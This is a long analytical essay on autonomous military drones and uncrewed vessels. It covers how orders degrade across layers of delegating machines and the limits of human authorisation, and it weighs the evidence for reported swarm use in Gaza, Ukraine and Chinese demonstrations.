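DARPA's Gremlins programme launched X-61 drones from the wing of a C-130 transport plane and tried to catch them again in flight. DARPA (2020) reports nine attempts to catch three drones that autumn. The attempts came within inches of success, but the drones and the docking device moved more than engineers had expected. DARPA's *Gremlins Program Demonstrates Airborne Recovery* (2021) reports one successful catch a year later, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *C-130 Catches an X-61 Gremlins Vehicle in Airborne Recovery Test* adds that an X-61 crashed during the same tests. The drones flew in formation autonomously, but the C-130 had a human crew.

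In May 2025 Ukraine's digital minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, announced the first combat use of an uncrewed carrier aircraft that can take two attack drones up to 300 kilometres behind enemy lines. He told reporters that its AI "independently identifies and selects targets", according to the Kyiv Independent. The aircraft appears to be the Gogol-M. Janes (2025) reports that it can fly for ten hours and that the small drones can travel another 10 to 20 kilometres after release. Army Technology reports that it can return for reuse from missions of up to 100 kilometres each way, and that a mission costs $10,000.

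The developer's account in Espreso suggests that the software has a narrower choice. The small drones look for predefined targets such as air bases, missile sites and air defences, so humans probably fix the types of target and the software picks the particular launcher or parked aircraft. Details of the strikes remain classified, so outsiders can't tell how often the drones hit the right target. Other units were less advanced. In April 2025 a member of one, quoted by Euromaidan Press (2025), said the unit was still developing a feature to lock released drones onto a target.

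Russian forces use a cheap carrier, the Molniya-2, to take small attack drones more than 25 kilometres. Molniya carriers also relay radio signals for other drones, according to the Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank. Geekweek Interia's *Ukraińcy dopadli "statek-matkę". Przenosiła dwa dodatkowe drony* (2026) reports that Ukrainian troops shot one down with two attack drones still attached.

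China's Jiutian is far larger. It weighs up to 16 tonnes at take-off and can carry six tonnes for up to 12 hours, according to TWZ's *China’s High-Flying Swarm Mothership Drone Has Flown* (2025). It is intended to carry more than 100 *loitering munitions*, drones that circle until they find a target and then crash into it, according to Honrada (2026) in *China pairs undersea drone mothership with multidomain war vision*. But Zhao (2025) explains in *Large, unmanned jet makes maiden flight* that the first flight, in December 2025, was short and tested only the overall design and basic flight performance. The swarm launch shown on Chinese state television was a rendering.

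In these cases, the carrier is known only to transport small drones and sometimes relay their signals. There seems to be no public evidence that a carrier has chosen targets in combat and assigned them to the drones it released. The closest example is probably a company demonstration, Scout AI's video of ground vehicles launching drones.

### What happens to an order on the way down

In *recursive delegation*, a machine that has received a task hands part of it to another machine, which may do the same again. Each layer has to make the order more definite for the layer below. For example:

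| Layer | Task it receives | What it does with the task |
|---|---|---|
| Group controller | Keep enemy air defences from firing on our aircraft this afternoon | Sends a carrier to search a valley and attack air-defence vehicles |
| Carrier drone | Search the valley and attack air-defence vehicles | Releases a small drone against a launcher at certain coordinates |
| Small drone | Attack the launcher at these coordinates | Flies into whatever its image software labels a launcher there |

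Each step is sensible, but the final instructions no longer include the purpose of the original order. If the enemy crews switch off their radars and hide all afternoon, that purpose has been achieved, but the drones will still hunt them. Armies try to avoid this by telling subordinates what the commander two levels up wants to achieve. A small drone could store that statement, but its software would have to be able to use it.

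An order can also pass through several machines unchanged. In *Team Players*, Strachan imagines a watch officer who identifies an underwater intruder and orders a group of three drones to strike it. One drone receives the order by laser and repeats it by sound to the other two, one of which destroys the intruder and itself. The officer chooses the target but not which drone to lose. Strachan warns that a language model in such a chain would tend to fill gaps in an order, and wants any delegated authority to be explicit, limited and reversible.

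To see how errors add up, suppose each layer keeps the meaning of an order 95% of the time. After three layers the chance that the meaning survives is:

$$0.95^3 \approx 0.86$$

About one order in seven would change before it reached the lowest level. The 95% figure is invented, and some changes would be harmless, such as searching two roads in a different order.

The multiplication is valid only if the layers fail independently. Otherwise, the share of orders that survive could be anywhere from 85%, if no two layers ever fail on the same order, to 95%, if all three always fail on the same ones. So 86% is close to the worst case. Layers that run the same language model may well misinterpret the same ambiguous phrases, and then more than 86% of orders would survive.

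Layers may also check one another, as a human subordinate does by explaining an order back to the superior. This requires passing the original order down with the tasks, because a layer that receives only coordinates has nothing to check them against. If the checks correct four out of five mistakes, the error rate per layer falls from 5% to 1%, and 97% of orders arrive intact. Layers running the same software would probably catch fewer mistakes, because they could all misread "air-defence vehicle" in the same way.

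Mistakes near the top also reach more drones. If a carrier launches 100 loitering munitions, and the carrier and each munition interpret their orders correctly 95% of the time, about ten munitions per mission go wrong on average. About half of these failures are errors by single munitions, and the rest come from the one mission in 20 where the carrier gets the order wrong and all 100 munitions follow it. If engineers can do only one thorough check, it should be on the carrier.

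### Who authorises the second launch?

Suppose a human approves an attack on a radar, and a carrier with two drones releases the first one, which misses. The carrier may release the second if the human approved destroying the radar, but not if the human approved only one attack. If the first drone hits the radar and the carrier's camera then detects a missile launcher 5 kilometres away, neither approval covers a second launch.

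Releasing a small drone from a larger one is close to committing it to an attack. A small drone with 20 kilometres of range can't fly home from 100 kilometres behind the front, so once released it will either attack something or be wasted. A human who wants a real choice needs to make it before the release.

The Gogol-M's small drones complicate this because, according to Espreso, they can land and wait in ambush. A drone beside a runway could still be waiting hours after the carrier has gone, under a permission to attack that nobody has reviewed since take-off.

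NATO's rule that commanders can't delegate more authority than they received suggests a solution. Engineers could limit each permission to a target, a number of drones and an expiry time, and let each layer narrow these terms but never widen them. If the carrier's permission ends at 18:00, the permission of the drone beside the runway ends then too. A second launch at the radar is allowed if the commander approved two drones, but a launch at the new missile launcher needs new approval.

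Under this rule, the person who set the terms has authorised any second launch within them, and nobody has authorised a launch outside them. The drawback is that a carrier without a link would sometimes have to pass up a good target. On a one-way flight it would also lose the unused drone, so commanders would be tempted to write very broad terms before take-off.

### Uncrewed ships

The US Navy is buying vessels for much longer missions. In September 2026 it ordered 30 medium uncrewed surface vessels from three companies at an average of $40 million each, according to *US Navy taps 3 firms to build MUSVs* (Ceder, 2026). Seven companies had tested vessels at sea. The first deliveries are due before the end of fiscal year 2027.

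TWZ's *Navy’s Drone Ship Plans Get Shaken Up Again* reports that the Navy's requirements include a range of 2,500 nautical miles at 25 knots with a 25-tonne load in moderate waves. At that speed the fuel lasts 100 hours, or just over four days. As a rule of thumb, a ship's hourly fuel use rises with the cube of its speed, so at 15 knots the same fuel would last about 19 days. Generators and bad weather would shorten that, while refuelling at sea, which the Navy also requires, would extend it.

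The vessels must be able to follow the international rules for avoiding collisions, stay inside or outside marked zones, and keep operating with their radios and radar silent. The Navy would also like, but does not require, them to carry out five days of planned manoeuvres without any contact.

Saronic's 180-foot Marauder, one of the winning designs, went through more than 140 scenarios in the Navy's sea tests (Schuler, 2026, *Saronic Wins Navy Production Contract for 180-Foot Autonomous Surface Vessel*). MarineLink's *U.S. Navy Selects Saronic for Sea Testing of MUSV Marketplace Program* (2026) gives its range as up to 5,400 nautical miles. SOFX (2026) reports that an older vessel, Seahawk, joined the fleet in April 2026 and was due to deploy with the aircraft carrier USS Theodore Roosevelt and its escorts.

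These tests show good progress in building ships that can sail without a crew, but they provide much less evidence about groups of ships. The Maritime Executive's *Prototype Warfare* (2026) argues that a 2,500-mile voyage demonstrates an engineering capability, but that the Navy must repeatedly sail such a vessel alongside destroyers and supply ships to learn how to use it when communications degrade.

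In *Maritime Unmanned Surface Vessels*, Gassler and Trinque (2026) told a Senate subcommittee that the Navy plans to use uncrewed systems to scout, screen, harass and wear down the enemy, and crewed ships to assure command and control of them in the hardest conditions. Using crewed ships this way would shorten the gaps in contact, but they would have to stay within range of the group or use a relay.

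Ukraine's sea drones have the best combat record. RUSI notes that Ukraine, which has almost no conventional navy, used them with deception and persistence to force Russia's Black Sea Fleet to disperse. According to Reuters, most of them are remote-controlled and cost about $250,000 each. Their success shows how much damage uncrewed boats can do, but it provides little evidence about whether software can run them for weeks. *Ukraine floating FPV drone carrier takes naval warfare to a new level* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a Ukrainian sea drone that launches small attack drones.

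China may be preparing for long underwater missions. Honrada describes a ship about 200 metres long under construction in Shanghai, with a hangar for perhaps four uncrewed submarines, each 35 to 45 metres long. The ship could service and rearm them far from the coast. The Chinese military hasn't commented on the ship, which might have a civilian purpose.

### Two accidents in 2025

One of the smaller American drone boats stalled during a Navy test off California in July 2025. Reuters reports that while officials tried to fix a software fault, another drone boat hit its side, vaulted over the deck and crashed back into the water. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) describes footage in which the moving boat approaches at high speed and hits a wave before riding up over the stalled one.

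A few weeks earlier, a drone boat had suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat towing it. The support boat's captain fell into the water. Rescuers picked up the captain, who declined medical attention.

A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents resulted from software failures combined with human error, including communication breakdowns between the boats' onboard systems and separate autonomy software. The Pentagon then paused, without giving a reason, a nearly $20 million contract with L3Harris, which supplied some of that software.

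Two accidents are too few to estimate a failure rate, and the Navy has continued to buy such boats. Saronic, which built one of the two boats that collided, has since won a production contract worth more than $400 million for its Corsair. Still, the reported cause is relevant to layered control, because the trouble apparently arose where one program had to pass instructions to another, and every added layer creates another such connection.

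### Orders get old

A group may lose contact for six hours just after receiving the position of an enemy ship. At 15 knots, the ship can travel 90 nautical miles in that time. If its course is unknown, it could be anywhere in a circle of about 25,000 square nautical miles, slightly larger than Austria.

The vessels may not be able to search the whole circle. If each vessel's sensors reach 10 nautical miles to either side and it sails at 25 knots, ten vessels can search about 5,000 square nautical miles an hour, but by the sixth hour the circle is growing by about 8,500 square nautical miles an hour. The controller therefore has to rank the places the ship is likely to have gone, using an estimate of what its captain is trying to do. When the group finds a ship of about the right size 80 miles away, software also has to decide whether it is the same ship.

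Rules of engagement can change while a group of vessels is out of contact. Suppose a group starts five days of silence, and a ceasefire begins 30 hours later. For the next 90 hours, the group still has permission to attack ships that its country has agreed not to attack. An allied navy might also send ships into the area, or the convoy that the group is supposed to protect might turn back while the group continues to guard its route.

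Navies had this problem long before software. On 30 June 1815, the American warship Peacock attacked the British brig Nautilus near Java, more than four months after the war between the two countries ended. The peace treaty had allowed 90 days for the news to reach such distant waters, and that period had ended about six weeks earlier. The British commander told the Americans about the peace, but the Peacock's captain suspected a trick.

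An uncrewed group would face the same difficulty with a message announcing a ceasefire, because an enemy could have forged it. Encryption helps a great deal against forgery, and permissions that expire limit what the group can do if a real message never arrives. A commander might let the group watch and report for three weeks but attack only within six hours of its last contact. An enemy could then stop the group from attacking by jamming its communications for six hours, as with the armed drones at the bridge.

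### Fuel, breakdowns and other ships

On a long mission, the fuel a group uses early limits what it can do later. By the same rule of thumb, a six-hour chase at 25 knots uses as much fuel as 28 hours of patrol at 15 knots. A controller that sends a vessel after a doubtful contact on day 2 may leave a gap in the patrol on day 15. A human could set a limit on chases beforehand, but the right limit depends on how many contacts appear, which nobody knows when the group sails.

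Breakdowns are worse without a crew, because nobody is aboard to replace a clogged filter. If each of ten vessels has a 2% chance per day of a fault that stops it, about seven will still be working after 20 days. The controller then has to spread these seven more thinly or give up part of the area. It also needs instructions on whether to stay with, abandon or sink a disabled vessel carrying secret equipment.

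The Navy would like an operator to be able to shut down a vessel's engines remotely after a fault, but the vessel would then drift. A 180-foot ship drifting in a shipping lane at night is a danger to other vessels, and the July 2025 collision began with a boat that had stopped.

Most ships a vessel group meets will be civilian. The collision rules specify when a vessel must give way, but they also rely on good seamanship, for instance around fishing boats with nets out. Ten vessels could each follow the rules and still block a narrow channel together.

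Radio silence makes these meetings more dangerous. A silent vessel can't use radar, which emits radio waves, or broadcast its position to other ships. Suppose a commander orders silence on Monday and thick fog comes down on Wednesday. The group can slow down and arrive late, switch on its radar and reveal itself, or carry on and risk hitting a trawler. The commander's order doesn't cover this choice, and the group can't ask without breaking the silence.

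### How much like a submarine captain?

Submarine captains already may spend weeks at sea without transmitting, while deciding which contacts to follow, when to break off and sometimes whether to attack. One could argue that if navies accept this, they can accept an uncrewed group that does the same within a marked area.

A submarine that sends nothing can still receive messages, so headquarters can broadcast a ceasefire without expecting a reply. A silent group of surface vessels could receive broadcasts more easily, since its aerials are above water. Headquarters could then keep the group's orders up to date unless jamming or a fault stopped it from receiving.

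The comparison with a crewed submarine fails on the question of authority. A captain holds command, answers for what the submarine does, and can recognise when an order no longer makes sense because the situation has changed in ways its author never imagined. The captain can also consult other officers who might see things differently, which a group of vessels running identical software cannot do. In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped practice depth charges around the Soviet submarine B-59, which had lost contact with Moscow. By one officer's account, the captain ordered the crew to ready a nuclear torpedo, then calmed down after consulting two other officers and surfaced. Accounts of that day differ, and the incident hardly shows that humans are safe when they are out of contact.

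The comparison also fails because an uncrewed vessel has more room for caution. Captains need freedom to shoot partly because hesitation can kill everyone aboard. Gassler and Trinque expect uncrewed vessels to take on more risk than crewed ones, and a vessel with no crew can wait for a better look, or even let the enemy fire first. The Navy might lose $40 million, but that is much easier to accept than losing a crew. The argument is weaker when the group is screening a destroyer, because its hesitation could then kill the destroyer's crew.

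## Reported use in Gaza and Ukraine

Most evidence about group controllers comes from simulations, trials and company demonstrations. Israel's armed forces reportedly used coordinated groups of drones in war in May 2021, and Ukraine's have reportedly done so since 2024. Both reports are probably true in outline, but what the software decided is much harder to find out. News stories use "swarm" both for groups in which each drone watches its own field and for groups that choose whom to bomb.

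### Gaza, May 2021

The main source is an Israeli company commander known publicly only as Major "Mem", a Hebrew initial. According to UAS Vision, the major said the unit flew more than 30 sorties with drone swarms during the 11-day campaign. The swarms collected intelligence and "assisted other drones to carry out attacks on the targets". The Israeli firm Elbit made the drones and worked with the unit to improve the system during the fighting.

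A Times of Israel report, carried by the American blog Legal Insurrection, describes the flights in more detail. It says small flocks of quadcopters flew over southern Gaza, with each drone watching a particular patch of land. When Hamas or another group launched a rocket or mortar, the swarm found the launch site, according to the report, and other armed aircraft or ground units attacked it.

The software may therefore have divided up only the surveillance. Even that is uncertain, because an officer could have drawn each drone's area on a map beforehand. If one drone ran low on battery and its neighbour took over its area, the group would count as a swarm in the strict sense. The published accounts don't include anything like this, or any explanation of who approved the attacks.

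Other accounts give the drones a larger role. According to a July 2021 article in the trade publication Defense Update, excerpted by Daily Alert (2021), the unit's drones struck the selected targets themselves and then assessed the damage. The same article dates the first use to 6 May, four days before the campaign began, so either the date is wrong or the unit was already flying. An article quoted by NAE, a French aerospace network, acknowledges that little is known about the event but maintains that the drones made collective decisions.

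The OECD's *Israel Deploys Autonomous AI Drone Swarms in Combat for the First Time* (2021), an AI-generated summary in a database of AI incidents, makes the strongest claim, that the drones identify and attack targets "without human intervention after mission launch". The major described swarms that helped other drones to attack, which doesn't support this claim.

Later sources provide stronger evidence for the unit than for its software. TurDef's *Israel Uses AI-Controlled Drone Swarms in Combat* reports that the Israeli military formally acknowledged the use, but relies on the same major's remarks to the news site Walla. A later Defense Update article explains that the paratroopers converted a mortar company into a "seek-and-destroy" company, and names the defence ministry and army bodies behind the project. It describes drones that work in groups to gather intelligence, find targets and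 attack them, but as the company's purpose rather than as a record of a particular operation. It doesn't show that software assigned targets in 2021 or in any later Israeli campaign.

### Swarmer's drones in Ukraine

The Ukrainian reports are more specific. The Wall Street Journal (September 2025) reported on Ukrainian attacks that used software from the company Swarmer. Militarnyi's *Ukraine Uses Autonomous Drone Swarm Against Russian Forces* summarises the story. An anonymous officer said that one unit had used the system more than 100 times, usually with three drones. The system had reportedly also flown missions with eight drones, and the company had tested it with 25. The first missions, about a year earlier, laid mines, and later ones attacked soldiers, equipment and infrastructure.

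In a standard mission against a trench, the decisions are divided like this:

1. The operator marks an area to search.
2. When the group has found a target, the operator gives the order to attack.
3. A reconnaissance drone plots a route for two drones carrying small bombs.
4. Those two drones settle when to drop their bombs, and in what order.

Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian forces using drone swarms that autonomously locate and strike targets* (2025) reports that the bombers are large quadcopters that can each drop 25 small bombs or grenades along a trench. If one drone fails, the others take over its job, according to The Decoder's *Ukraine now uses AI-controlled drone swarms against Russian targets in military operations*. This ability makes the group a swarm in the strict sense, even though it has only three drones.

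The software seems to make only a small share of the decisions here. Two bombers can attack in only two orders, and which goes first makes little difference to the soldiers in the trench. With eight drones, one scouting and seven bombing, there are 5,040 possible orders, but most would probably do much the same damage. Timing can matter more, because if the bombers wait four minutes for a good moment, a soldier may climb out to surrender. It is unclear from the published reports whether the operator could still call off the attack.

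It is also unclear what the operator sees before giving the order. According to Ukrainska Pravda, the reconnaissance drone identifies the target. SAN's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drone swarms against Russian forces* reports that Swarmer says a human must authorise any attack. Both can be true, but an operator who sees only a marker on a map, rather than a clear picture of a trench, cannot judge the target and has to trust the drone's label.

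SAN also reports that the drones at first overloaded their networks by sending one another too much information, the same bottleneck that researchers expected from auctions in large groups. The software reportedly cut the crew from nine people to three: a planner, a navigator and an operator. If both figures refer to the usual mission with three drones, the crew fell from three people per drone to one, which is still far from one person directing a hundred drones.

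### More than 100,000 missions

Swarmer's own numbers are far larger than the officer's. In Defense One's *This Ukrainian startup has re-invented drone swarming*, Swarmer's founder, Serhii Kupriienko, claimed more than 70,000 operations. A company press release in February 2026 put the total since April 2024 at more than 100,000 combat missions, and Swarmer repeated that figure in its third-quarter results that November (Swarmer, 2026).

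Swarmer said in its February release that its technology had "completed" these missions, but in its November results it said that its software had "supported" them. Supporting a mission could mean coordinating eight drones or just helping one drone navigate, and Swarmer's statements don't distinguish between the two.

If other units flew 100 missions a year, as the officer's did, about 550 of them would have had to use the software for the whole 22 months from April 2024 to February 2026 to reach 100,000. Yet Kryzhanivska (2026) reports in *Drone warfare in Ukraine* that in spring 2026 Kupriienko described cooperative autonomy as not yet widespread. Some units may have flown far more often than the officer's, but the total probably includes many missions with a single drone. Swarmer has sold shares on Nasdaq since March 2026, so it has an incentive to make the number sound impressive, though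 inventing it would carry legal risk.

Kupriienko also told an interviewer that one swarm can now include up to 690 drones. The largest group in the combat reports had eight, so his figure probably describes what the software is designed to handle.

A commander might send ten drones to find and strike tanks or jammers in a marked area. Kupriienko compares this to a kill box, where whoever assigns the task must make sure there are no civilians inside, as with a salvo of Grad rockets. The drones then work within priorities fixed beforehand. An operator can step in when a single drone goes wrong, but Kupriienko says this becomes impossible with a swarm, so the designers have to prepare the system for failures in advance.

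Fink and Westlake (2026), who also write as developers of Swarmer's systems, describe a different arrangement in *NATO Drones*. The software works out which drone is best placed to continue, based on its location, payload and chances of survival. The operator then confirms the target and makes the final decision on whether to engage. A human therefore approves each attack, rather than a plan as in Kupriienko's example. The same software could presumably run either way, and it isn't publicly known how often Ukrainian units use each.

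Drones are only partly comparable to rockets. Rockets land within a minute or two of firing, so a check for civilians is still fairly recent when they hit. Ten drones might search for half an hour, and a family could drive into the area in that time. Unlike rockets, drones can observe a target before striking it, but this protects the family only if the image software recognises a civilian car.

### Other Ukrainian developers

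Kupriienko estimates that one to two dozen Ukrainian companies are working on swarms. Kryzhanivska reports that Swarmer spent the six or seven months before May 2026 preparing its software for groups of ten or more small attack drones, which would be a step up from three bombers and scouts.

The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (November 2026) reports that the Da Vinci Wolves battalion uses group control to deliver cargo at the front. This is the best-documented recent use, and it doesn't involve weapons. The operator marks an area on a map, and the software calculates routes that keep the group's drones from colliding. The drones take off one after another and fly without GPS. The operator can switch between them with one click and steers each by hand only in the final minutes.

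Here the software flies the drone to the target area and a human completes the attack, the reverse of the modules that take over at the end. This would give every armed drone a human pilot at the most important moment, but it limits the pace of attacks. If each drone needs three minutes of steering, one operator needs 24 minutes to steer eight.

The ministry said the battalion's deliveries doubled within a month but didn't publish the number of deliveries. It also didn't mention drones taking over one another's jobs, so this may be a carefully planned convoy rather than a swarm.

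### Shahed raids and Russian group control

Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026) argues that Russia's mass raids with Shahed drones are not swarms, though journalists often call them that. Russia makes thousands of these drones a month and sends hundreds at a time, mixed with decoys, to overload Ukraine's air defences. Each drone generally follows an assigned route, and there is no public evidence that the drones divide up targets or reassign them after losses. The RUSI commentary from July 2026 mentions evidence that salvos of hundreds have been less efficient than smaller ones, and attributes this to a lack of suitable planning software.

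Russian drones are becoming better connected. Moroziuk (2026), in *'Very difficult to defeat'*, reports that Russia has put cameras on long-range attack drones and uses mesh networks, in which drones relay one another's signals, to strike Kyiv precisely. A mesh could let drones coordinate, but it could also increase human control by carrying video to a distant pilot, and an observer on the ground couldn't tell which it was doing.

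Physical evidence of Russian autonomy concerns single drones. On 6 July 2026, a small winged drone apparently trying to reach a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia hit a wall, and the wreckage killed three civilians. Ukrainian investigators examined the remains of this drone and others, and believe they can prove that Russia lets AI choose the final target, according to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), which summarises a New York Times story. If they are right, the drone had engagement autonomy, but that would not show that a group controller sent it there.

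Militarnyi's *Russians Used Claude to Develop Software for Drone Swarms* (2026) reports that Anthropic identified a group of Russian developers who had used its Claude model to create software for an autonomous swarm of strike drones. This is direct evidence that Russians are working on group control, but not that they have used it in combat.

### Operation Spiderweb

Ukraine's attack on Russian bombers in June 2025 is a weak example for a different reason. Its success came mainly from 18 months of human preparation. Ukrainian agents hired unsuspecting drivers to take the drones, hidden in wooden sheds on trucks, close to the air bases. The 117 quadcopters did great damage, although estimates vary. Ukraine's security service claims they hit 41 aircraft, while Scientific American reports that even conservative counts have a dozen or more bombers destroyed.

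Scientific American treats the operation as more than a mass launch because the drones could recognise a bomber and attack it without constant steering. But each of the 117 drones attacked on its own, so they did not act as a coordinated group.

### Is the dispute only about a word?

In the RUSI commentary, Robert Tollast concludes that swarms have not been used "on any meaningful scale" on Ukraine's battlefields. Much of his apparent disagreement with Swarmer is about the definition of a swarm. He uses the word for groups of collectively intelligent drones that react to new situations by themselves. He already knew about Swarmer's missions. In September 2025, according to Firstpost, he called them an important milestone, though not yet a full swarm in the strictest sense.

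The answer changes with the standard:

| Standard | Swarmer's usual mission | Shahed raid | Spiderweb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dozens of drones or more in one operation | No | Yes | Yes |
| Drones exchange information and adjust to one another | Yes, as reported | No public evidence | No |
| Hundreds of drones react together | No | No public evidence | No |

Drone groups that meet the top row's definition of a swarm are in the news every week, but none has yet been seen that meets the bottom row's. The middle row's definition best fits the questions about delegation, because even three drones can make a decision that a human would otherwise make.

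Part of the dispute is factual. If one in ten of Swarmer's 100,000 missions used several drones that could take over one another's jobs, that would be 10,000 group missions, and it would be hard to deny that this was a meaningful scale. If only a handful of units flew 100 such missions each, Tollast would be right under either of the stricter standards. Militarnyi's 2026 assessment is closer to Tollast's, crediting Swarmer with elements of real swarm behaviour but concluding that neither side has achieved it at scale.

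### How strong is the evidence?

The most openly documented case has the least to do with attacks:

| Kind of source | What it supports | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Defence ministry, naming the unit (Ukraine, cargo) | Software plans routes for a group at the front | No weapons, and no delivery figures |
| Officer known by an initial (Gaza) | More than 30 sorties with groups of drones | Little about what the software decided |
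| Anonymous officer (Ukraine, Swarmer) | More than 100 uses by one unit | Outsiders can't check the unit or its results |
| Company claim (Swarmer) | Wide use of the software | Commercial interest, and no separate count of group missions |
| Wreckage (Russia) | Software chose the final target on single drones | One side in the war did the analysis |

The anonymous officer is probably the best source on groups of armed drones. The officer has less commercial interest than Swarmer and described an unglamorous routine with three drones, which is easier to believe than 690. But a serving officer may want Ukrainian technology to impress allies and frighten Russia. Other articles about these missions add little support, since most retell the Wall Street Journal's story.

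Wreckage could provide much better evidence about drone groups than it has so far. If investigators recovered the memory of two drones from the same attack and found messages in which one gave up a target to the other, they would have direct evidence of coordination. They would still need to rule out a human having sent the instruction through the same network.

Outsiders also can't check how often the groups hit the wrong target, or how often operators refused an attack that the drones had prepared. Above all, they can't tell how often the software changed a human's plan, because the officer's account is compatible with both rare and frequent changes. For example, a planner might expect drone A to bomb a trench first, at 02:10, and drone B to follow. If the drones did this in 95 of 100 missions, the software mostly carried out the plan, but if they departed from it in 60, the software made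 many of the decisions. It would then matter a great deal whether the software had swapped the two drones or moved the attack to another trench.

Swarmer says its missions have generated terabytes of data, and Kupriienko wants engineers to be able to trace every error to its cause. If the company has records of the plan, the operator's orders and what each drone then did, it might be able to count the changes and sort them by how much they mattered.

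## Chinese swarm demonstrations and intelligentized warfare

The largest group in the Ukrainian combat reports had eight drones. In January 2026, Chinese state television reported a test in which one soldier controlled more than 200 drones. China hasn't fought a major war since 1979, so the evidence about its swarms comes from demonstrations, research, procurement notices and extensive military writing about who should decide what.

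### What intelligentized warfare means

China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), divide their modernisation into three stages. *Mechanization* adds machinery, *informatization* adds networks and data, and *intelligentization* adds AI. *Intelligentized warfare* is the kind of war they expect the last stage to bring. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) reports that the PLA is now working on the second and third stages together. It wants to use AI to analyse huge amounts of data so that it can decide faster and strike more precisely. In July 2026 China's leader, Xi Jinping, told the Communist Party's Politburo that the PLA should make more use of "unmanned intelligent technologies" (Varma, 2026, *Enhance use of AI to develop intelligent military*).

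Much of the theory appears in the *PLA Daily*, the newspaper of the Central Military Commission, the party body that commands the PLA. *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* (Takagi, 2025) examines about 370 of the newspaper's articles on military theory from 2023. Of these, 132 discussed intelligentization, and 40 dealt with military decisions. Many writers expected AI to help commanders decide faster and so seize the initiative.

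Some expected this to happen in phases. At first, AI would only advise commanders, for example by describing similar past wars. Later, it would turn a commander's guidance into a complete operational plan. Eventually, it would keep working during the battle and dominate decisions. The middle phase is much like the language-model planners described earlier. The last phase is mission-level autonomy on a far larger scale, because the software would also change the plan during the fighting.

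Takagi also found many warnings in the same newspaper that unmanned weapons might escape control, or that operations might outpace political leaders and escalate a crisis. Some authors insisted that humans would remain in charge on the battlefield for the foreseeable future.

Chinese writers don't entirely agree on how command should be divided between humans and AI. *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare*, by the American research organisation CNA, surveys 52 Chinese articles from 2017 to 2020. CNA found that the writers kept humans in command at the strategic level but expected only limited human control over machines at the tactical level. Iida (2022), in *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs*, describes a bolder assumption that AI will take command and make decisions alongside human officers, with each making up for the other's weaknesses. According to CSBA's *How Chinese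 Strategists Think AI Will Power a Military Leap Ahead*, theorists also expect such collaboration to improve the PLA's centralized decision-making.

These writers seem to want strong human command at the centre and fast machines at the front, which leaves the officers in between awkwardly placed. In a June 2026 *PLA Daily* article, Zhu Yelei and Cai Chao advised commanders to use technology for precise control of the most important forces, but not to get lost in local details or stifle subordinates' initiative within their tasks. They wrote that how closely commanders supervise should depend on the mission, the battlefield and the subordinates' ability.

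### From 67 drones to more than 200

Some of the main demonstrations show *coordinated flight*, in which drones keep formation or arrive together. A script can achieve this. Others show *adaptive tasking*, in which the group reassigns tasks among its drones in response to events.

| Date | Group | Coordinated flight | Adaptive tasking |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2016 | 67 fixed-wing drones | Flew as a group | Not shown |
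| June 2017 | 119 fixed-wing drones | Gathered in the air, split up and closed in around a target | Not shown |
| September 2020 | Truck with 48 launch tubes | Launched in quick succession and flew together | Not shown |
| January 2026 | More than 200 fixed-wing drones | Flew in formation | Claimed: drones negotiate and switch roles |
| March 2026 | Atlas system, up to 96 drones | Launched from trucks and flew as a group | Claimed, but hard to separate from a prepared plan |

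The state-owned China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC) was responsible for the first three demonstrations. The 2017 flight had 16 more drones than the American Perdix test, but its operators could have chosen the groups and the target before take-off. The 2020 test, which also included drones dropped from a helicopter, was mainly an advance in launching, since an army that can launch dozens of drones from a truck doesn't need a runway.

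The Decoder reports that China's military parade in September 2025 focused on uncrewed vehicles, including combat aircraft designed to fly with crewed jets. Neither the parade nor the first flight of the Jiutian carrier drone that December tested the software of these vehicles.

The January 2026 report by the state broadcaster CCTV made a much stronger claim. Asia Society (2026) dates the broadcast to 20 January and identifies the tester as the PLA's National University of Defense Technology. According to NDTV, such drones can use algorithms to divide tasks among themselves. DroneXL (2026) adds that each drone can switch between scouting, acting as a decoy and attacking after negotiating with the others by radio. The university developed the algorithm through simulator training and live flights.

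If that is accurate, the group is a swarm in the strict sense. A convincing demonstration would be to switch off a scout without warning and see whether an attack drone takes over its job, which would provide better evidence than flying two hundred drones in formation.

A university researcher, Xiang Xiaojia, also said that the drones had an anti-jamming algorithm and could plan their own paths when jammed. Path planning is platform autonomy, but negotiating roles depends on radio messages, so a jammed group might keep flying and lose the ability to reassign jobs. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *China's Civil-Military Drone Fusion* (2026) quotes a similar claim by CETC's engineers about their swarm of 96, that the drones can finish the mission together "even with zero signal". The drones can still coordinate by radio if only the link to the operator is down, but if the links between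 drones are down too, each has to work from its last task and what its sensors detect.

CETC's Atlas system had its first full public demonstration on 25 March 2026. According to EurAsian Times (2026), each launch truck carries 48 drones, the same number as in 2020, and one command vehicle can control 96. The demonstration covered the whole sequence from reconnaissance to strike, but the sequence alone doesn't show whether software matched the drones to the targets during the flight or people did so beforehand.

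The claimed ratio of one soldier to 200 drones is also a poor guide to how many people are needed to supervise attacks. If a third of the drones were armed and each of those proposed one attack in an hour, there would be about 67 proposals to judge. At two minutes per judgement, and with operators busy no more than 70% of the time, this would take four operators. One soldier could launch and direct the group, but would have to approve most attacks without examining them properly, or as a batch.

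*Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors* (Liang, 2026) summarises an article in which one of CETC's own institutes warned against confusing the spectacle of hundreds of drones with combat effectiveness and complained of hype in the industry. The institute claimed that China had fully mastered formation changes, route planning and dynamic task allocation for large groups of fixed-wing drones, but acknowledged that tactical innovation and adaptation against an opponent were "still being explored". It described groups of identical drones as mature and mixed groups as a future step.

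CETC's admissions are more credible than its boast, because it sells swarms. They also fit what is known about the algorithms. Dividing a known list of jobs among identical drones is fairly easy, but it gets harder when an enemy keeps changing the list by hiding, jamming and sending decoys. By CETC's account, the eight mixed drones at the bridge could be harder to coordinate than 200 identical ones.

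### What research and procurement add

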